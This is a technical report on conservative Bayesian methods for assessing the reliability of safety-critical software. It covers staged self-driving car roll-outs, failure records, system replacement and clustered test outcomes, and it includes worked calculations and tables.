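A worst-case survival probability can also help to decide how fast to introduce a new system. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose keeping the risk of mishaps acceptable during the roll-out while safe operation provides evidence for expanding it. Their main concern is self-driving cars. In the 2021 preprint, they aim for enough confidence that accidents are improbable in the early phases, rather than trying to show in advance that a car matches a good human driver.

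*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how this works. The operator uses CBI to calculate a lower bound on the probability of no failure before a "confidence horizon", which is a limited distance ahead. The deployment policy sets the next period of operation according to that bound. If the period passes safely, the operator adds it to the record and recalculates the bound, and the better prediction allows wider use.

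The formulas for α alone show how quickly exposure could grow. Suppose a vehicle has completed 1,000 trips without a mishap, and the operator wants a worst-case probability of at least 99% that each new stage will be mishap-free. The figures below were calculated for this reference on the assumption that trips are independent demands.

| α | Longest next stage, as a share of all trips so far | Stages needed to reach 100,000 trips |
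|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 128 |

With α = 0.9, the first stage is about 290 trips, and the last few are more than 10,000 trips each. An operator who would accept 97.4% per stage could double the total number of trips at each stage and finish in seven stages.

With α = 0.9, the chance of any mishap is at most 10%, however many stages the roll-out has. Adding the 1% limits for eighteen stages gives a higher figure, 18%, because the stages have different worst-case priors and no single prior makes all of them as risky as their limits allow.

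With α = 0.9 and no record, the worst case assigns the remaining 10% probability to a vehicle that crashes on every trip, so the worst-case risk on the first trip is 10%. The 1,000 initial trips in the example therefore have to take place where a failure does little harm, such as on a closed track or with a safety driver who can take over. If the operator is also 99% confident that the vehicle has a mishap on at most one trip in 2,000, this confidence bound reduces the worst-case risk on the first trip to about 1%.

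## Adding more confidence points and a floor

A belief in fault-freeness is one way to get past the limit that a single confidence bound sets. Bishop and colleagues also considered having the assessor add a second bound at a smaller value, y′, with a larger doubt, x′. For example, she might be 99% confident that P is at most y = 0.0005 and 50% confident that it is at most y′ = 0.00005.

### How a second bound moves the limit

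The two statements divide the scale into three parts. A probability of 1 − x′ lies at or below y′, x′ − x lies between y′ and y, and x lies above y. Before any testing, the worst case puts each part at the top of its range, so the expected pfd is

(1 − x′)y′ + (x′ − x)y + x.

This comes to 0.01027 in the example, only slightly below the 0.010495 for the first bound alone, because the 1% doubt still accounts for most of it. The second bound starts to matter as successes accumulate. Systems at y′ pass long tests more often than systems at y, so the posterior probability concentrates at y′, and the expected pfd falls towards y′ instead of y. The table compares this with a 50% belief that the system has no faults (own calculation, except for figures given earlier).

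| Failure-free demands | Only 99% confidence in 0.0005 | Adding 50% confidence in 0.00005 | Adding 50% belief in no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010270 | 0.010245 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000227 | 0.000190 |
| 10,000 | 0.000500 | 0.000077 | 0.000027 |
| 100,000 | 0.000500 | 0.000053 | 0.000003 |

The second bound also lets her claim confidence in targets between y′ and y. With the first bound alone, her guaranteed confidence that P ≤ 10⁻⁴ stays at zero no matter how long she tests. With both bounds, it starts at 50% and reaches 92.6% after 50,000 successes (own calculation).

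Bishop and colleagues called this remedy theoretical. To support a target below y, the assessor has to choose an even lower y′ and state her confidence in it. That confidence will often be very small and come from the tail of the distribution, which experts judge badly.

The result is not very sensitive to the figure she gives, which partly answers the objection. To bring the worst-case expected pfd down to 10⁻⁴ in the example, she needs about 5,500 failure-free demands if her confidence in 0.00005 is 50%, 22,000 if it is 10%, and 52,000 if it is 1% (own calculation). Lowering her confidence from 50% to 1% therefore makes the test less than ten times as long, so she can give a deliberately low figure and still get past the limit at y. But she still needs some evidence for that figure, and an expert who has no idea what happens below 0.0005 cannot defend even 1%.

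### What one failure undoes

All these results assume a record without failures. Early work on CBI dealt only with such records because it concerned nuclear protection systems, where any failure is serious. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with failures in 2019, because self-driving cars crash and an assessor needs to know what she can still claim after a crash.

The factor in Bayes' rule for r failures in n demands is L(p) = pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. If there is at least one failure, L is zero at p = 0, rises to a peak at p = r/n and then falls. A failure is therefore evidence against very low values of P and for higher ones.

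An assessor with one confidence bound could have all her favourable belief at P = 0. A failure rules out P = 0, so her worst-case expected pfd rises to 1. Her guaranteed confidence in any target b also falls to zero, because all the remaining doubt can lie above b. This happens whether she sees one failure in ten demands or one in a hundred million.

### Why a floor helps

The remedy is a floor, ℓ. Zhao and colleagues, for example, set it at 10⁻¹⁵ fatal events per mile to allow for tyre and engine failures. Accident statistics roughly indicate how often such failures kill people.

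An assessor can strengthen the case for a car that has had a failure by denying that it could be nearly perfect, though this seems paradoxical. The floor leaves her confidence in y unchanged at, say, 90%, but restricts where that 90% can lie. Values near zero are the best place for it until a failure occurs. A nearly perfect car would almost never produce a failure, so belief placed near zero keeps little weight after one. The floor excludes the values at which her favourable belief would have lost the most weight.

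The theorem of Zhao and colleagues gives the exact result. For a target b above y, the guaranteed confidence that P ≤ b is

(1 − x)L(u) ÷ [(1 − x)L(u) + xL(v)].

The favourable belief is at u, whichever of ℓ and y makes the observed record less likely. L has a single peak, so its lowest value between ℓ and y is at one end. The doubt is at v, the value at or above b that makes the record most likely. This is the larger of b and the observed failure rate r/n. With no failures, u is y and v is b, and the formula reduces to the one for a single confidence bound.

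After a few failures in a long record, u is usually ℓ and v is b. If ℓ is far below b, the number of demands needed for confidence c is then about

n = (r ln(b/ℓ) + ln{[c/(1 − c)] × [x/(1 − x)]}) ÷ b.

Each failure adds ln(b/ℓ)/b demands to the requirement. The floor ℓ appears only inside a logarithm, so a rough value is good enough for many purposes, but the requirement grows without limit as ℓ approaches zero.

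### Road testing after a fatality

The earlier example assumed 90% prior confidence in a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. With that prior, 69 million miles without a fatality were enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The table shows how many miles the same claim requires if there is one fatality (own calculation).

| Floor, in fatal events per mile | Miles required with one fatality |
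|---|---|
| None | No number is enough |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 2.6 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.56 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.92 billion |

With the floor at 10⁻¹⁵, one fatality makes the test more than 22 times as long. The worst-case prior puts the 90% prior probability on a car that kills someone once in 10¹⁵ miles. A car slightly worse than a human driver is about 11 million times more likely than that car to have had the fatality, and it takes well over a billion fatality-free miles to outweigh that evidence. The classical method requires about 435 million miles after one fatality, up from 275 million (own calculation), so the strong prior belief no longer shortens the test as it did before the fatality.

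The assessor can be uncertain about the floor. If she puts 10% of her belief below 10⁻¹⁵, 80% between there and the developers' aim, and 10% above the aim, the requirement rises only from 1.56 to 1.57 billion miles (own calculation). In the worst case, the failure rules out the 10% below the floor, but the 80% keeps enough probability that later miles can still raise her confidence.

Zhao and colleagues published two examples that use the same 90% prior confidence and floor, and require 95% confidence that the target is met. In the first, with one fatality and a target of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, CBI requires 3.88 billion miles and a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. The second represents long use on public roads, with 43 fatalities and a target of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, which is 20% below the human rate. CBI then requires 78.9 billion miles and the uniform prior 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues consider all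 these distances prohibitive, but defend the larger CBI figures because CBI does not rely on optimistic assumptions implicit in the shape of a prior.

Their table also lists much lower classical figures, 243 million miles for the first example and 4.97 billion for the second, which are not comparable with the others. In the first example, one fatality in 243 million miles makes the observed rate equal to the target, which cannot give 95% confidence that the true rate is below the target. At 95% confidence, the classical method gives 1.15 billion miles, the same as the uniform prior (own calculation).

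A company might also blame a fatality on bad luck, leave the car unchanged and ask to continue testing until it has restored its earlier claim. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many extra miles this would take. In the example above, a company that had just completed its 69 million miles would need almost 1.5 billion more. The extra distance at first rises with the length of the clean record, because a longer record supports a stronger claim, which is harder to restore. It peaks at about 66 billion miles (own calculation).

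Beyond that peak it falls steeply, and once the total passes about 106 billion miles it settles near 9.2 billion, the reciprocal of y. By then, even a car that met the developers' aim would probably have had several fatal crashes, so y has replaced the floor as the worst place for the favourable belief. The claim b is also very close to y, so cars at b and y are almost equally likely to have had one fatality, and the fatality now favours the doubt only slightly.

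### Why survival needs three intervals

Salako and Muhammad also studied records with failures, but they asked for the probability of surviving the next m demands. Their assessor assigns probabilities to intervals of P, as in the general problem described earlier, and does not have to rule out any value. They show that if the record contains both failures and successes, she needs at least three intervals to guarantee a nonzero probability of survival, because two intervals amount to a single confidence bound.

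With a third interval, some belief in the middle interval remains after the failure and cannot move up to 1. The lower boundary of that interval is a floor for the belief inside it. Salako and Muhammad say she needs strong evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

Two confidence bounds create three intervals that each hold some probability only if she states her confidence in each bound exactly. "At least 99% confident" works as well as "exactly 99% confident" when there are no failures, but not after a failure. If she is at least 50% confident in a bound of 0.00005 and at least 99% confident in a bound of 0.0005, one feasible prior puts the whole 99% at zero. The middle interval is then empty, and she again has no guarantee. She has to state a minimum probability for the middle interval, which means giving a reason to think that the system has faults but rarely fails.

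An assessor who gives a probability α to fault-freeness (P = 0) still needs three intervals above zero, because a failure removes both α and the belief in the interval next to zero.

### When no later success is enough

A failure also lowers the limit that the worst-case survival probability approaches as successes accumulate. If the three intervals meet at y′ and y, as in the first example, the limit is (1 − y′)ᵐ without failures. After a failure it is only (1 − y)ᵐ, because the belief below y′ is gone and the belief in the middle interval can all lie at y, so the second bound no longer improves the limit.

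If an operator requires a survival probability S, no number of later successes is enough when

y > 1 − S^(1/m).

The right-hand side is the pfd at which a system would survive m demands with probability S. An assessor whose middle interval extends above this value cannot recover from even one failure.

The first example assumed exact confidence of 50% in a pfd bound of 0.00005 and 99% in a bound of 0.0005. After 10,000 successes, the worst-case expected pfd was 0.000077. If the system had failed on one of those demands, the worst-case expected pfd would be 0.000501, and no further testing could bring it below 0.0005 (own calculation). A plant that needs a pfd of 0.0001 could have accepted the system before the failure, but on these beliefs it could never do so afterwards.

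In an example from Salako and Muhammad, an assessor puts 90% on fault-freeness (P = 0), 9% on values up to 10⁻⁶, 0.9% on values from there to 10⁻⁵, and the remainder on higher values. Without failures, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands approaches 100% as the record grows. After a failure, it can never exceed 90.5%, or 0.0045% if the two boundaries are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ instead. Her 90% belief in fault-freeness then contributes nothing, so the outcome depends on an interval to which she gave less than 1%.

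### The comparison with a uniform prior

After a safety-critical program fails during a test and the fault is fixed, testers can keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that this is more conservative than restarting the count from zero. They used a uniform prior to calculate how many demands the test should then contain. Salako and Muhammad had compared this prior with its three-interval description, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and they extended the comparison to records with failures. The table shows the total number of demands, including failures, required for a probability of 0.990105 of surviving the next 46 demands.

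| Failures | Uniform prior | CBI with three intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 as published; 61,140 recalculated |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The published CBI figure for one failure appears to be too low. It matches a prior that puts the middle interval's probability at the point 10⁻⁶, but for this record putting it at 10⁻⁴ gives a worse result. The chance of survival after 52,320 demands is then 0.9895, so the assessor needs about 61,140 demands to meet the requirement (own calculation). The other two CBI figures agree with the theorem.

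Under the uniform prior, each failure adds about 4,600 demands, roughly the number that keeps the observed failure rate at the highest acceptable pfd, 2.16 × 10⁻⁴. Under CBI, the number of demands each further failure adds approaches about 25,000 (own calculation). After several failures, the worst case places the middle interval's belief at a pfd of 10⁻⁶. A system with a pfd of 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ is 216 times as likely to fail on a given demand as one at 10⁻⁶, so each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the worse system by 216, and it takes about 25,000 successes to cancel that. As failures accumulate, the ratio between the two columns therefore falls from ten to about five but does not approach one.

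For this requirement, the highest acceptable pfd is also the threshold of no recovery. The boundary at 10⁻⁴ is below this threshold, so the assessor can always recover from a failure with enough successes. If she moved the boundary to 3 × 10⁻⁴, a single failure would make the requirement unreachable under CBI, while under the uniform prior she would still need 9,229 demands to meet it.

Both columns use the same probabilities for the three intervals, but the uniform prior also assumes that the probability within each interval is spread evenly. The difference between the columns is the amount of testing that this assumption replaces, which is about 199,000 demands with nine failures. Above 10⁻⁴, an even spread puts nearly all the probability on systems that fail so often that a few thousand demands would expose them, whereas the worst case puts it all just above the acceptable pfd. In the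 middle interval, an even spread puts most of the probability at values where failures are fairly plausible, whereas the worst case for nine failures puts it all at 10⁻⁶, where nine failures are almost impossible. An assessor is entitled to the shorter test only if they can justify the even spread on grounds other than convenience.

The interval probabilities are also unrealistic, since they imply 99.99% confidence before testing that the pfd is above 10⁻⁴. Suppose an engineer instead assigns 1% probability to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, 90% to one between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and 9% to one above 10⁻⁴. To meet the same requirement under CBI, she needs about 280 demands if there are no failures and about 8,900 if there is one (own calculation). The failure makes the test more than 30 times as long, but she still needs slightly fewer demands than under the uniform prior.

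## Adding a belief that a new system improves on an old one

An assessor often has a long failure-free record from before a change to the system or its operating conditions. For example, a plant may have replaced its protection software, or a car company may have retrained its driving software or moved its cars to another city. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and conditions were identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this can be too strict. A small change can ruin reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still evidence, though weaker.

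Some regulators already judge a new system by comparing it with an old one. French railway law requires that a change keep safety at least at its previous level, and the US Food and Drug Administration clears some medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) expresses such claims as partial prior beliefs and extends CBI from one system to two.

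### One prior for two failure probabilities

Write P₁ for the old system's pfd and P₂ for the new one's. A joint prior gives a probability to every region of a square whose sides both run from 0 to 1, where each point is a possible pair of values. If the old system has handled k demands without failure and the new one n, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each pair by

(1 − p₁)ᵏ(1 − p₂)ⁿ.

This assumes that failures of the two systems are independent once both pfds are fixed. The old record can then raise the assessor's guaranteed confidence in the new system only if she holds a belief that links P₁ and P₂. Three such beliefs matter here, and in all of them "improvement" includes the case where the two systems are equally good:

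- Certain improvement: Pr(P₂ ≤ P₁) = 1.
- Probable improvement: Pr(P₂ ≤ P₁) = φ, where φ is less than 1.
- Unconditional improvement: Pr(P₂ ≤ P₁ | P₁ = p) = φ for every value p. The assessor would keep the same confidence in the improvement even if she learned exactly how good the old system was.

The last belief implies the second, but not vice versa. Suppose a newer development process has produced the better system in 95% of comparisons with an older process. This supports probable improvement with φ = 0.95. But if the old system turns out to be exceptionally good for its process, its replacement is less likely to match it.

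A claim of unconditional improvement needs evidence about the change itself. For example, engineers might add an independent monitor that can also shut the reactor down. The new system fails only on demands where the old one would have failed too, so P₂ cannot exceed P₁, whatever P₁ is. The remaining doubt is whether adding the monitor introduced a new fault.

Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where an assessor has given φ a numerical value. They suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for a bug fix, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse.

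### Doubt about the old system and doubt about the change

Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that P₁ is at most 0.001 and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. If both statements are true, P₂ is also at most 0.001. In the worst case, the two statements are never false together, so her doubts of 1% and 10% add up to 11%, and her confidence that P₂ is at most 0.001 is only guaranteed to be at least 89%. In general, if her doubt is x about the old system's bound and 1 − φ about the improvement, her doubt about the same bound for the new system is at most x + 1 − φ.

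The results for a single confidence bound then apply. Littlewood and colleagues give a worst-case expected pfd for the new system of 0.111 before testing, 0.0051 after ten failure-free demands and 0.00104 after 1,000. With φ = 0.5, the figure after 1,000 demands is still only about 0.0013 (own calculation). If the improvement is certain, the bound before testing is 0.011.

As with any single confidence bound, no amount of testing brings these figures below the bound, here 0.001. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to state a further belief about how good the old system might be. If she also gives it a 50% chance of having no faults, then with φ = 0.9 there is at least a 40% chance that the new system has none. The new system's worst-case expected pfd then drops below 0.00004 after 10,000 successes.

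A complete distribution for P₁ also helps, but any doubt about the improvement still limits how low the bound on the new system's expected pfd can go. With φ = 0.9, the worst case is that the new system is worse than the old one exactly when P₁ is lowest. The bound then cannot fall below the 10th percentile of P₁. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's expected pfd is about 0.001 and this limit is about 0.0001.

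### Why the old system's distribution is too optimistic

Littlewood and colleagues prove that the seemingly cautious choice of using the old system's distribution as the new system's prior can be optimistic once testing starts, even if that distribution is well supported and the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse.

Suppose the old system's pfd, P₁, is 0 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 with probability 0.1. The new system is the same except that any fault is milder, giving a pfd of 0.05 instead of 0.5, so it is certainly no worse than the old one. The table shows the new system's expected pfd under the prior borrowed from the old system and under its own prior (own calculation).

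| Failure-free demands on the new system | Borrowed prior | Its own prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.0068 | 0.0043 |
| 4 | 0.0034 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | 0.000054 | 0.0031 |

Before testing, the borrowed prior is ten times too pessimistic because it allows for a severe fault that the new system does not have. After ten demands without a failure, it is 57 times too optimistic. A system with the severe fault fails half the time and has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten demands, so passing almost rules out that fault. A system with the milder fault has a 60% chance of passing, so most of the doubt about it remains.

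If the assessor knows only that the new system is no worse than the old one, she has to allow for any milder fault. After ten successes, the expected pfd is highest, at 0.0037, when the fault has a pfd of about 0.094 (own calculation).

If the old system's prior is smooth, the worst case follows it up to some value z and places all the probability above z at z. This is consistent with certain improvement because it only moves the new system's pfd down, but it moves the probability to where the test is worst at detecting faults. The next table uses an example from Littlewood and colleagues, in which the old system's pfd has a beta distribution with a mean of about 0.001. I calculated the borrowed figures myself.

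| Failure-free demands | Borrowed prior | Worst case with certain improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.000138 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 |

The error is small at first, but after 100,000 demands the borrowed prior gives a figure about three times too low.

### Old miles and new miles

Car companies change their software and their routes often, so they have the most to gain from old records. Salako and colleagues consider a car that has driven in one city without a fatality and will soon move to a second, where the company believes conditions are similar or easier. They round the human fatality rate to 10⁻⁸ per mile and assume the developers aim for 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this aim in each city, and she wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver in the second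 city.

If she ignores the first city, she needs 75 million fatality-free miles in the second. The table shows how many she needs if she combines the first city's record with a claim of probable improvement (calculated for this report from the paper's formulas).

| Fatality-free miles in the first city | φ = 80% | φ = 95% | φ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 million | 81 million | 77 million |
| 75 million | 88 million | 51 million | 12 million |
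| 460 million | 92 million | 17 million | 0 |
| 10 billion | 188 million | 112 million | 0 |

A strong claim and a substantial record together can remove the need for most or all of the new testing. With φ = 99%, the assessor needs no new miles after 460 million old ones. The 80% claim does not reduce the testing at all. Her two 90% beliefs already allow a worst-case prior in which the second city is no worse with probability 90%, and an 80% claim does not rule that prior out.

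Oddly, the table also shows that using the old record can require more miles than ignoring it, and that a very long record is worse than a moderate one. The worst-case prior for φ = 95% explains both results.

| Prior probability | Car in the first city | Car in the second city |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Meets the aim | Meets the aim |
| 5% | Just worse than a human driver | Just worse than a human driver |
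| 5% | Nearly perfect | Just worse than a human driver |
| 5% | Has a fatality every mile | Meets the aim |

One safe mile in the first city rules out the last row. That row was favourable to the second city, so the guaranteed confidence there falls from 90% to 89.5% (own calculation). Further safe miles remove the second row, which raises the confidence again. After billions of safe miles, even a car that meets the aim would probably have had a fatality in the first city, so belief shifts to the third row, where the car is nearly perfect in one city and inadequate in the other.

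This is consistent with the rule that a further sound belief cannot weaken a conclusion. The conclusion weakens because the assessor combines extra data with beliefs that don't specify how the cities are related, much as in the coin example of dilation. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the third row, because experience rarely supports such a belief, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. They advise her to check whether her evidence supports a further belief that would rule it out, and warn against choosing a form of claim because it gives the best number.

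Zhao and colleagues had studied a version in which the assessor has no separate belief about the second city, or about a new version of the car. They use the unrounded human rate and start from the 69 million miles that give 95% confidence in the first city. If she is certain of improvement, she needs no more miles. With φ = 99% she needs about 19 million, and with φ = 80% about 177 million (own calculation; they give 170 million). The last figure is more than twice the first city's because 80% confidence in improvement helps her less than 90% confidence in the aim itself.

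If the new system is certain to improve on the old one, the old miles count in full as new miles. This doesn't contradict the warning about borrowed priors, because the worst-case prior for confidence in a target already places the doubt just above that target. A smaller miss isn't possible, so knowing that the new system is no worse cannot move the doubt anywhere more harmful.

### A reactor with a short history

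In the nuclear example in Salako and colleagues, the old protection software has a much shorter record of 100 demands without failure. Engineers have built its replacement with the same basic methods but better formal verification. The assessor is equally confident that each version has a pfd of at most 10⁻⁶. The table shows her guaranteed confidence that the new version's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ after it passes 10,000 test demands (calculated for this report from their formulas).

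| Confidence that each version meets 10⁻⁶ | Ignoring the old version | φ = 80% | φ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 86.2% |
| 90% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 96.0% |

The paper reports that a stronger improvement claim matters more when confidence in the 10⁻⁶ aim is weaker. But neither the stronger nor the weaker claim gives a better result than ignoring the old version. A system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ would pass all 100 demands 99% of the time, so the old record provides almost no evidence about this target.

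If the old version had instead passed 50,000 demands, an assessor with 70% confidence in the aim and φ = 99% would reach 99.3% confidence. With φ = 80%, she would reach only 86.4%, almost exactly what she would reach without the old version's record (own calculation).

### Improvement however good the old system was

Salako and colleagues tried a compromise between probable and unconditional improvement, in which the assessor applies φ separately to good, middling and bad values of P₁. In the vehicle example, with 75 million old miles and φ = 95%, this reduces the requirement only from 51 to 49 million new miles (own calculation). A very long old record still does harm, because the worst case can pair a nearly perfect old system with a bad new one inside the "good" range.

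Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, solved the full unconditional case for an old record that grows without limit. Their setting has a target b and an aim y, and φ is larger than the assessor's confidence that either system meets y. After n failure-free demands on the new system, her guaranteed confidence that P₂ ≤ b approaches

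φ(1 − y)ⁿ ÷ [φ(1 − y)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This is the formula for a single confidence bound, with φ in place of her confidence in the aim. Given the old system's record, the belief about the change in effect replaces the prior belief about the new system. This is useful when engineers can verify a modification more convincingly than they can verify a whole machine-learning system.

Probable improvement does much worse when the old record is very long. The table shows the guaranteed confidence it gives for the car with φ = 95%, before any driving in the second city (own calculation).

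| Fatality-free miles in the first city | Guaranteed confidence with probable improvement |
|---|---|
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 10 billion | 86.2% |
| 50 billion | 10.3% |

With unconditional improvement, the guaranteed confidence approaches 95% instead of collapsing. For any value of P₁, the new system is no worse than the old one with probability 95%. A longer record for the old system changes the weight on each value of P₁ but not that probability, so belief cannot build up on the combination of a nearly perfect old system and a bad new one.

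The advantage is greatest soon after the change. With no new miles, the assessor has 95% confidence instead of the 90% she would have without the old record. After 100 million new miles, she has 98.1% confidence with the old record and 96.0% without it, and after 300 million, 99.7% and 99.4% (own calculation). Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues proved only the limiting result, so an assessor with a modest old record cannot use their formula directly.

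In 2024 Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini added a prior belief in fault-freeness. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, this work showed how operating data from before a change can improve claims when there are few data from after it. A short calculation of my own illustrates why the combination is useful.

Suppose the assessor gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults and believes in unconditional improvement with confidence φ = 95%. She wants to know how likely the new system, which has no test record, is to survive its first m demands. Whatever P₁ is, there is a 95% probability that the new system is at least as likely to survive as the old one. In the remaining 5%, the worst case is that it fails on its first demand. Its guaranteed survival probability is therefore 0.95 times the old system's guaranteed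 probability of surviving m more demands.

Without any record from the old system, this gives at least 47.5% for a future of any length. The guarantee rises to 78.7% if the old system has survived m demands, and to 92.5% if it has survived ten times m. The old system's record reduces her doubt about faults the two systems may share, but it cannot remove the 5% doubt about the change.

### Moving a system to a different environment

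The same mathematics applies to one system in two environments. P₁ is then its pfd in the old environment, P₂ is its pfd in the new one, and the improvement claim is that the new environment is no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against reusing priors here, since an assessor who keeps her old distribution because the new environment is easier may be too optimistic after testing there.

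Engineers can create such a pair of environments by making a test harsher than real service. Suppose demands come in several types, and the system fails on type i with probability qᵢ. If type i makes up a share tᵢ of all demands, the pfd is the sum of tᵢqᵢ. A stress test raises the shares of the types with the highest qᵢ without changing anything within each type. If the engineers have identified the hard types correctly, the pfd in the test is at least as high as in service, whatever the exact values of qᵢ.

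For example, suppose the system fails on hard demands with probability 10⁻³ and on easy ones with probability 10⁻⁵. If half of the test demands are hard but only 5% of those in service are, the pfd is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ in the test and 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ in service. If the engineers have confused the two types, so that 95% of the demands in service are hard, the pfd in service is 9.5 × 10⁻⁴, almost twice as high as in the test (own calculation).

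Which claim the engineers can make depends on how they identified the hard types of demand. If a known hardware limit makes some demands harder, Salako and colleagues accept that P₂ ≤ P₁ whatever P₁ is, apart from a small doubt about the analysis and the test software. If the engineers know only that similar programs have tended to fail more often on those demands, the evidence supports a claim about averages, E[P₂] ≤ E[P₁]. This particular program may have its faults on other demands, and the test would then miss them.

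Zhao and colleagues note that a major software update or a move to another country will change the probabilities of both the failures that a car's safety subsystem can catch and those it cannot. Evidence that the driving software has improved is therefore not enough to show that the whole car has. A claim of improvement has to cover the complete system in the environment where it will operate. The reuse of Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5 rested on the mistaken claim that the new rocket would be no more demanding for the software.

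## When the test model or the records are in doubt

CBI protects against a poor choice of prior, but it takes the statistical model of testing and the test record as given. Almost every result so far assumes that demands are independent and that the number of failures contains all the relevant information about them. If either assumption is wrong, even the most pessimistic answer over all feasible priors can be too optimistic.

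### Outcomes that cluster

Independence is a reasonable assumption for a reactor shutdown system if demands are rare and the software and plant return to the same state after each one. It is less plausible for a car or a flight control system, where inputs change gradually. The inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together, so a system that enters that region may fail several times before it leaves. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make another failure more likely.

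Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, brought such doubts into CBI. They use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz with two unknowns, the pfd p and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. If λ equals p, demands are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster and so do successes, which is positive dependence. If λ is smaller, failures and successes tend to alternate, which is negative dependence. To keep the overall failure probability at p, the chance of a failure straight after a success has to be (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The probability of n successes in a row is therefore

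(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If outcomes are independent, a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing 4,602 demands. If λ is 0.99, the same system fails in bursts that last 100 demands on average, separated by long periods without failure, and its chance of passing all 4,602 rises to 95% (own calculation). If λ is 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so the chance of passing is 1 − p, however long the test. A system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ would then pass a test of any length with a probability of almost 0.9999.

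The assessor states how confident she is that demands are independent and divides her remaining doubt between positive and negative dependence. She doesn't have to estimate λ. CBI then searches all joint priors over p and λ that are consistent with these statements.

### Why confidence can fall during a clean test

The example in Salako and Zhao uses a target pfd of 10⁻⁴, taken from the Sizewell B assessment. The assessor has a complete prior for the pfd. She is 90% confident that demands are independent and gives each kind of dependence a 5% probability. The table shows her confidence that the pfd meets the target under one of their three priors, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10,000 (own calculation from their theorem).

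| Failure-free demands | Certain of independence | 90% confident of independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 17% |

The guaranteed confidence peaks at about 83% and then falls towards zero, although the system never fails. The worst-case prior puts the 5% doubt about positive dependence on systems that miss the target but have perfectly clustered outcomes. Such a system could easily pass a million demands in a row, but almost any system that meets the target with independent demands would be likely to fail at least once. Even one with a pfd of 10⁻⁵, ten times better than required, has less than a one in 20,000 chance of passing them all. Confidence falls because a longer failure-free record increasingly favours the clustered explanation.

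Doubt about negative dependence has no visible effect because, when the pfd is small, a system that never fails twice in a row has almost the same chance of a failure-free record as one with independent failures.

The clustered explanation is odd if taken literally, because if λ is 1 and the first demand succeeded, every later one will succeed too. The collapse in confidence therefore concerns the pfd, not the chance of surviving more demands of the same kind. The explanation becomes a practical worry if something about the test itself produced the successes. Salako and Zhao mention unrepresentatively easy test cases and a failure detector that misses failures. Those conditions no longer hold once the system is in service. More testing under the same conditions cannot show whether the test produced the successes, but an independent check of the detector or of how engineers select test cases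 might.

### How much a possibly fault-free system helps

In their follow-up on possibly correlated tests, Salako and Zhao replace the complete prior with partial beliefs. Their reactor protection example is the one mentioned earlier, in which the assessor is 70% confident that the software has no faults. Because a fault-free system always passes, her guaranteed confidence in a target b keeps rising during a clean test, but it levels off at

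α ÷ [α + (1 − b)δ],

where δ is her doubt that allows for positive dependence. With α = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 93.3%. For 95% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the earlier requirement of about 21,000 failure-free demands rises to 24,000 when δ is 1% and 37,000 when it is 3%. Above about 3.7%, no number is enough (own calculation).

The higher the required confidence, the less doubt she can allow. The next table gives the lowest pfd bound that she can support with 99% confidence after 100,000 successes. In the right-hand column, she is 70% confident only that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. The first row agrees with the published figures, and I calculated the rest from the paper's formula.

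| Doubt that allows for positive dependence | 70% confident of no faults | 70% confident that P ≤ 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.25% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.35% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.29 | Above 0.5 |

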